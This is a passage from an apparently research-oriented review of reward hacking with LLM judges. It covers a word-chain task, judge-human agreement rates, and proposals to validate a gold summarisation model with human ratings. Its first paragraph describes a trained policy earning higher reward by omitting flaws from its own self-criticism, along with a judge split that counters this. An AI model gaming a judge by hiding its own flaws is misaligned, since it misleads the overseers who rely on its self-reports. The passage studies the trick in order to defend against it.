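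One of their tasks uses a different safeguard. The policy has to link two words through a chain of common phrases and criticise its own solution. The training judge reads both the chain and the criticism, so the policy can get a higher reward by leaving flaws out of the criticism. For the true reward, one judge scores the chain without seeing the criticism, and another checks that the criticism is genuine. Hiding the persuasive part of a response counters this trick even if the test judge is no stronger than the training judge, but researchers have to know about the trick in advance.

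### Comparing the judges with people

Biddulph and Carroll also checked their judges against human labels. Two people each labelled 120 examples. The judges agreed with them 88% of the time, and the two people agreed with each other 93% of the time. *PromptOps* recommends comparing these two rates, because a judge can hardly be expected to agree with people more often than they agree with one another. The labels covered whether a response was hacking and whether the instructions or reasoning described the hack, but not overall quality, so they don't validate a gold win rate.

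Neither Ono and colleagues nor Ackermann and colleagues had people rate their trained policies. The closest human evidence comes from Frick and colleagues' study, in which Chatbot Arena voters saw no improvement in the policy trained with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. That model is from the same series as the gold model in the summarisation experiments, but Frick and colleagues used it to train a chatbot, and it may be better at judging summaries.

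People could check the gold model directly by comparing 400 of the certified policy's summaries with the human-written ones. The win rate would have a margin of error of about 5 points, small enough to tell Skywork's 60.0% from Gemma's 43.7%. People could also rank pairs of summaries from the same policy, which would show whether the proxy's on-policy accuracy is still as high when measured against human judgement instead of the gold model.
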